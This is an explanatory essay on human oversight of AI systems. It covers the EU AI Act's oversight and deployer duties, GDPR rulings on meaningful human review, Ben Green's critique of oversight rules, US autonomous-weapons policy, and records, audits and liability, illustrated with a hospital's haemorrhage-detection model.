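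Colleagues seem to be the closest comparison to neural networks, because nobody understands either by looking inside. Matthias observes that people invented examinations and psychological tests for this reason. But examiners also rely on a candidate's similarity to other people, as Sifakis pointed out about driving tests. They can't rely on this with a neural network, and the earlier experiments on predicting AI show that users who assume a model is similar to people are often wrong. Similarity also has a disadvantage, because two radiologists may overlook the same faint bleed for the same reason, while a model that fails differently may catch it.

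A colleague also has something to lose: she may have to explain herself and apologise, and she may lose her licence over a serious mistake. A model faces no such consequences, but the threat of liability can influence the vendor and the hospital. Cooper and colleagues revisit four obstacles to holding them accountable that Helen Nissenbaum described in 1996: many people contribute to a system, developers excuse bugs as inevitable, people blame the computer, and companies disclaim liability for software they own. Neural networks strengthen the excuse about bugs, since even a well-made network errs on some inputs, so a single missed bleed is weak evidence of negligence. Cooper and colleagues see a partial remedy in standards of care, which set out what sound work involves so that others can judge whether a developer met them.

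Even with such standards, someone may have to show what caused the harm. This was the obstacle in the first Air France judgment, even though investigators had recovered the flight recorders. Chiodo and colleagues suggest learning from British cases in which workers developed a deadly cancer after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could tell which exposure had caused the disease, so the courts divided liability in proportion to exposure. A hospital and a vendor might share the cost of a missed bleed in a similar way. But a court can measure asbestos exposure by how long someone worked for each employer, while it has no comparable measure of how much a physician and a model each contributed to a wrong diagnosis.

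## What law and weapons policy expect of users

A law that requires someone to oversee a machine assumes that people are able to do so. The experiments and field studies described earlier allow at least a rough check of that assumption.

### The overseer in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies many of its duties only to "high-risk" systems. Some of these perform tasks the Act lists, such as sorting job applications or scoring borrowers. Others are products, or safety parts of products, that EU law already regulates and that need an outside assessment before sale. The haemorrhage model would normally count as high-risk because it is a medical device.

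Article 14 of the Act covers human oversight. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, is addressed mainly to the provider, the company that puts the system on the market. The provider must supply the system so that the people who oversee it can do certain things, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table compares these with the evidence.

| What the overseer must be able to do | How realistic this is |
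|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations | Realistic for error rates, if someone has tested the system on similar cases |
| Notice anomalies and unexpected performance | Doubtful for one person: only six of 48 participants in the heart-sound experiment mentioned the system's decline unprompted |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Realistic, but awareness may not prevent the bias |
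| Interpret the output correctly | Depends on what "interpret" means |
| Disregard or reverse an output | Easy for a physician who knows that the output is wrong |
| Stop the system safely | Easy for a diagnostic model, harder for a vehicle or an agent halfway through a job |

"Interpret" can be read as requiring the physician to know what the output means. If the model is well calibrated, about three in ten scans given a probability of 30% contain a bleed. She should also know that an unmarked scan still needs a search. A vendor can teach both facts and test whether physicians have understood them. "Interpret" cannot sensibly require her to know how the network reached its answer. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives as a reason for the law that it is often impossible to find out why a system made a decision.

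Article 14 is weakest on noticing anomalies. It requires that overseers be "enabled" to detect them but does not specify how many they must detect. A vendor might argue that a warning in the manual and a stop button are enough. A regulator could instead ask for a trial that measures how many planted errors ordinary physicians catch when they use the model under normal time pressure.

The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law may waive this for police and border authorities. The second person helps less if both tend to make the same mistakes. For example, if each person confirms 30% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 9%, but that figure could be as high as 30% if the same resemblances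 fool them both.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer such as a hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the hospital has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

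Neither article places a duty on the physician, though her ordinary professional duties remain. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, objects that nobody says who the overseer is or how anyone will enforce the requirement. This is partly unfair, because Article 26 describes the qualifications an overseer needs. But it lets the deployer choose the overseer and sets no limit on workload. A hospital could assign the job to whoever is on shift and allow two minutes a scan, unless a regulator decided that "support" includes enough time.

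### Postponement and guidance

These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed tasks and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products, mainly because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports only one finished standard for high-risk systems, which covers how providers manage quality.

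The same regulation adds exceptions that matter for the haemorrhage model. The Commission may relax several requirements, including Article 14 but not Article 26, for products whose own legislation protects people equally well, and has until August 2027 to specify them. A vendor that starts selling a model before the deadline can keep selling it afterwards without meeting the new requirements, unless the model's design changes significantly.

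The regulation also weakened a general duty to train staff. Providers and deployers originally had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they must take measures to support that knowledge, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The change may matter less for catching errors than it seems, given the trial in which physicians still made mistakes after a 20-hour course in AI. A separate requirement still applies that overseers of high-risk systems be competent.

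Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, a company cannot escape the high-risk rules by adding a human reviewer. For the listed tasks, classification depends on the system's purpose. The person's role can matter indirectly, because a provider may claim an exemption for a system that only prepares a decision or improves work that a person has already completed, provided it does not profile people. The guidelines therefore treat a system that checks a finished human judgement as potentially less risky than one whose judgement a human checks. Having the person judge first resembles cognitive forcing, for which the experimental evidence is mixed.

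The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives more practical advice. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) warns that oversight is no "silver bullet". The EDPS regards a need for frequent human intervention to avoid harm as a defect, and says that nobody should put such a system into use until its developers have dealt with the risks.

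The EDPS checklist recommends a maximum workload for each shift, authority for staff to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal, and regular tests of staff working without the machine. It also recommends that the organisation reconsider its oversight arrangements when the system changes. The checklist suggests planting anomalies and measuring how quickly and accurately staff respond, which would reveal far more than the override rate, a measure it also includes. A low override rate, like a high approval rate for coding agents, may mean that reviewers are inattentive or that the system is usually right.

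Another suggestion is to audit a fixed share of decisions, such as 10%, but the number of decisions audited matters more than the share. An office that makes 200 decisions would audit 20, and if it found no errors, it could rule out only failure probabilities above 14%. An office that makes 3,000 would audit 300 and, with no errors, could rule out any above 1%.

### When human review counts as real

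Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects. The right has exceptions, such as explicit consent, but even someone who has consented can demand that a human intervene. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document, interprets "solely" as without meaningful human intervention. Organisations therefore have an incentive to put a person somewhere in the process, and courts have to decide whether that person's involvement is real.

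In 2018, European data protection authorities issued guidelines under which a person reviewing an automated decision must have the authority and competence to change it and should consider all the relevant data. In 2023, an appeal court in Amsterdam reached a similar view in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had closed on suspicion of fraud. Uber said that employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown their role to be much more than symbolic.

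Later that year, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan because of a poor SCHUFA score. The agency argued that it only calculated the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. This holds even if an employee of the lender formally signs the refusal.

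The ruling fits the evidence that people often adopt a machine's judgement as their own. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) gives the example of a British police tool that sorted suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers still decided whether to charge a suspect or offer a rehabilitation programme, but they frequently followed the tool. The EDPS recommends that deployers treat a system as if it were acting alone when people rely heavily on its recommendations.

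Outsiders can't easily tell whether a reviewer relies on a score or merely agrees with it, because a low override rate fits either case. A lender could find out by slipping some files with deliberately wrong scores into its staff's work. If the staff's decisions change when only the score changes, they are relying on it. Without such a test, a court has to judge from indirect signs, such as how much time reviewers had and which documents they could see.

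People affected by an automated decision may also ask for an explanation. In a 2025 case about another credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice held that a complicated formula was not a sufficient explanation. It suggested that the agency could explain how much different personal data would have changed the result. This is a sensible request for an opaque model, because the agency can change the data and run the model again without interpreting the network. The applicant would learn what her score depended on, but not whether it was accurate.

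### Whether oversight rules do harm

The legal scholar Ben Green argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He examined 41 policies on governments' use of algorithms, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The policies allow an agency to use a risky algorithm on condition that a person oversees it.
2. The evidence suggests that people cannot reliably do what the policies ask of them.
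3. So the condition does not remove the risk.
4. But it makes the algorithm look safe enough to adopt, and lets the agency and its vendor blame the overseer when something goes wrong.

Green wanted to replace this with what he called institutional oversight. An agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision and give evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency would need approval before using the algorithm.

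Much of the evidence in this field supports Green's second step, but not for every task. People improved on the AI when they were better at the task than it was. Physicians doing colonoscopies found more growths when a system showed them where to look. An agency could sometimes provide the evidence Green demands, and his proposal would then allow the oversight.

His fourth step depends on what else the law requires. Under Article 14, oversight is meant particularly for risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, which include rules on accuracy and training data. A regulator who enforces those requirements is not relying on the overseer alone, but Green's warning does apply to a regulator who accepts a poor model because a physician will check it.

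Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price responded to the general pessimism about oversight in *Humans in the Loop* (2023). They agreed that laws often add a person without considering what she can do. The EDPS quotes their warning that combining people and machines can produce "the worst of both worlds", for example when a slow reviewer delays a fast system and adds her own biases. But they pointed out that a person may be involved for reasons other than correcting errors. She may explain a decision to the person affected, treat him with respect, or slow down a process that moves too fast. They want legislators to state which role they intend and give the person what she needs for it.

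This is a good reason to keep a physician in the room even if she cannot improve on the model's accuracy. She can ask the patient what happened and tell him what the scan may mean. But this reason does not answer Green's objection to laws that rely on her to catch errors. A hospital can accept both positions by keeping her for the tasks she does well and using other safeguards for the errors she is likely to miss.

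*Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) also finds that both laws neglect the quality of oversight and the place of overseers in an organisation. The opinion piece *Humans-around-the-loop* (Banks, 2026) suggests they also overlook how professionals develop their judgement. They do so partly by consulting and disagreeing with one another, and may do this less if a machine that gives confident answers is always available. If Banks is right, a hospital that wants good overseers should give them time to discuss difficult scans with each other. Nobody seems to have tested whether that helps them catch more errors.

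### Human judgement over weapons

The AI Act does not cover systems that armed forces use exclusively for military purposes. In the United States, the main policy on autonomous weapons is a Department of Defense directive from 2012. It defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Under the directive, the design of these weapons must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" when commanders and operators decide to use force. The department kept this phrase when it revised the directive in 2023.

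*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) explains why the United States prefers "judgment" to "control". American officials thought that "control" might imply that a person must guide the weapon constantly. A US delegation to international talks gave the example of an operator who approves every strike but is only "reflexively pressing a button". This operator has control over the weapon but exercises hardly any judgment. In the American view, people can exercise judgment earlier, when they design and test the weapon and decide where to send it.

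Firlej and Taeihagh call this indirect control, as opposed to direct control, in which an operator can override the machine. The directive relies mostly on indirect control, through operator training and rigorous testing of hardware and software. But if a weapon cannot complete an attack as its operators intended, it must stop or ask them for further input.

Real users may well behave like the button-presser. In the test of Claude Code's permission requests, paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. A soldier under fire has more at stake than they did, but may also have less time and no independent view of the target. The American alternative shifts the burden to testing, but a low failure rate in trials may be a poor guide to the failure rate in battle, because an enemy will deliberately create situations that the testers did not expect. Hospitals have less of this problem,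 since their future patients will probably resemble past ones.

In United Nations talks under a treaty on conventional weapons, many states and campaign groups have instead used the phrase "meaningful human control". The treaty's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons and report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. A 2025 draft used the compromise wording "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In late 2025, more than 150 states supported a General Assembly resolution calling for the group to complete its work with a view to negotiations, while the United States and Russia voted against it.

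There is more agreement about practical limits. The experts' 2023 report recommended that, where necessary, states restrict the types of target a weapon may attack and the duration, area and scale of its operation. Like an input check on a verified network, these limits narrow the situations the system can encounter.

Suppose an autonomous weapon searches for military vehicles and wrongly identifies 1% of civilian vehicles as targets. If half a civilian vehicle per square kilometre enters its search area each hour, the expected number of mistaken attacks is

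0.5 × area × hours × 0.01.

A search of 100 square kilometres for ten hours would produce five mistaken attacks on average. Limiting the search to ten square kilometres and one hour would reduce the average to 0.05, or about one mistaken attack in 20 missions. Using the weapon only against warships in waters without civilian shipping could reduce the risk further. The commander can set these limits without understanding the weapon's network, but she needs to know who is in the area and that the 1% figure holds there.

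The International Committee of the Red Cross goes further and has called since 2021 for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Which weapons this would ban depends on what "effects" means. If separate and simpler mechanisms limit a weapon's targets, area and duration, a commander may be able to predict that it will strike only radar stations within a small area during the next hour, even though nobody could predict how a large network will classify every object it might encounter. This resembles the earlier philosophical requirement that a responsible person understand what a system can do, though they need not be able to explain its weights.

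### Moving the burden off the user

Other safeguards give more of the work to organisations with better access or more resources, although each still asks something of the user.

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) starts from how English courts review decisions by public bodies, looking at how an official reached a decision as well as at the result. The paper proposes that organisations keep records that allow the same kind of review of automated decisions, from the choice to buy a system to the consequences of using it. It argues that explanations of a model alone put too much of the burden on the people affected, who often cannot opt out of its decisions.

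For the haemorrhage model, such records might show why the hospital chose it and which patients the tests covered. They might also show which version analysed a particular scan, what appeared on the screen and how long the physician had. An investigator could then discover that she had only 90 seconds, or that the hospital had ignored earlier warnings. Cobbe and colleagues caution that incomplete records can lead investigators to the wrong cause. A log of only her clicks would show that she accepted a wrong reading, but not the pressure she was under.

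Keeping good records takes some of the user's time. The physician may have to enter her own reading before she sees the model's, then note the reason for any disagreement. The records also have to last longer than the AI Act's six-month minimum for logs, because a family may sue years after a missed bleed. Records usually help only after the harm, by supporting a claim or preventing the next mistake.

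Independent auditors can examine a system before anyone relies on it. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that auditors need to be able to inspect a model's weights and see documents about how the developer built and tested it, as well as query it. This would free them from the limits of testing from the outside. However, the earlier audits of models with hidden faults suggest that access to training data may be as valuable as tools for looking inside the network. The EDPS checklist recommends that independent auditors also examine the operators' role, since a good model can still give poor results when tired staff use it.

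A physician cannot carry out a technical investigation of the system, and an audit report means she does not have to. Someone at the hospital still has to confirm that the report covers the version they use and patients like theirs.

The AI Act requires deployers to monitor their systems, which helps detect declines in performance that a single user can seldom notice. A hospital can combine the results of many physicians and compare the model's readings with later diagnoses. This monitoring depends on physicians to report the errors they find, and on someone to follow up patients everybody thought were healthy.

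Liability gives developers a financial reason to prevent errors that no user could catch. In the United States, the draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Its wording seems to fit an agent that breaks into another company's computers better than a model that overlooks a bleed.

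The EU's revised rules on defective products are closer to the physician's case. A 2024 directive treats software as a product and covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes either point excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the person has shown that it is likely. The manufacturer remains liable to the patient even when someone else's mistake contributed to the harm, so a vendor could not defeat the family's claim by pointing out that the physician also missed the bleed.

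The family would still have to show that the model was probably defective, which a single missed bleed may not establish. They would need the hospital's records and perhaps an expert's tests. The vendor might also try to recover part of the compensation from the hospital, which would again raise the question of what the physician should have noticed.
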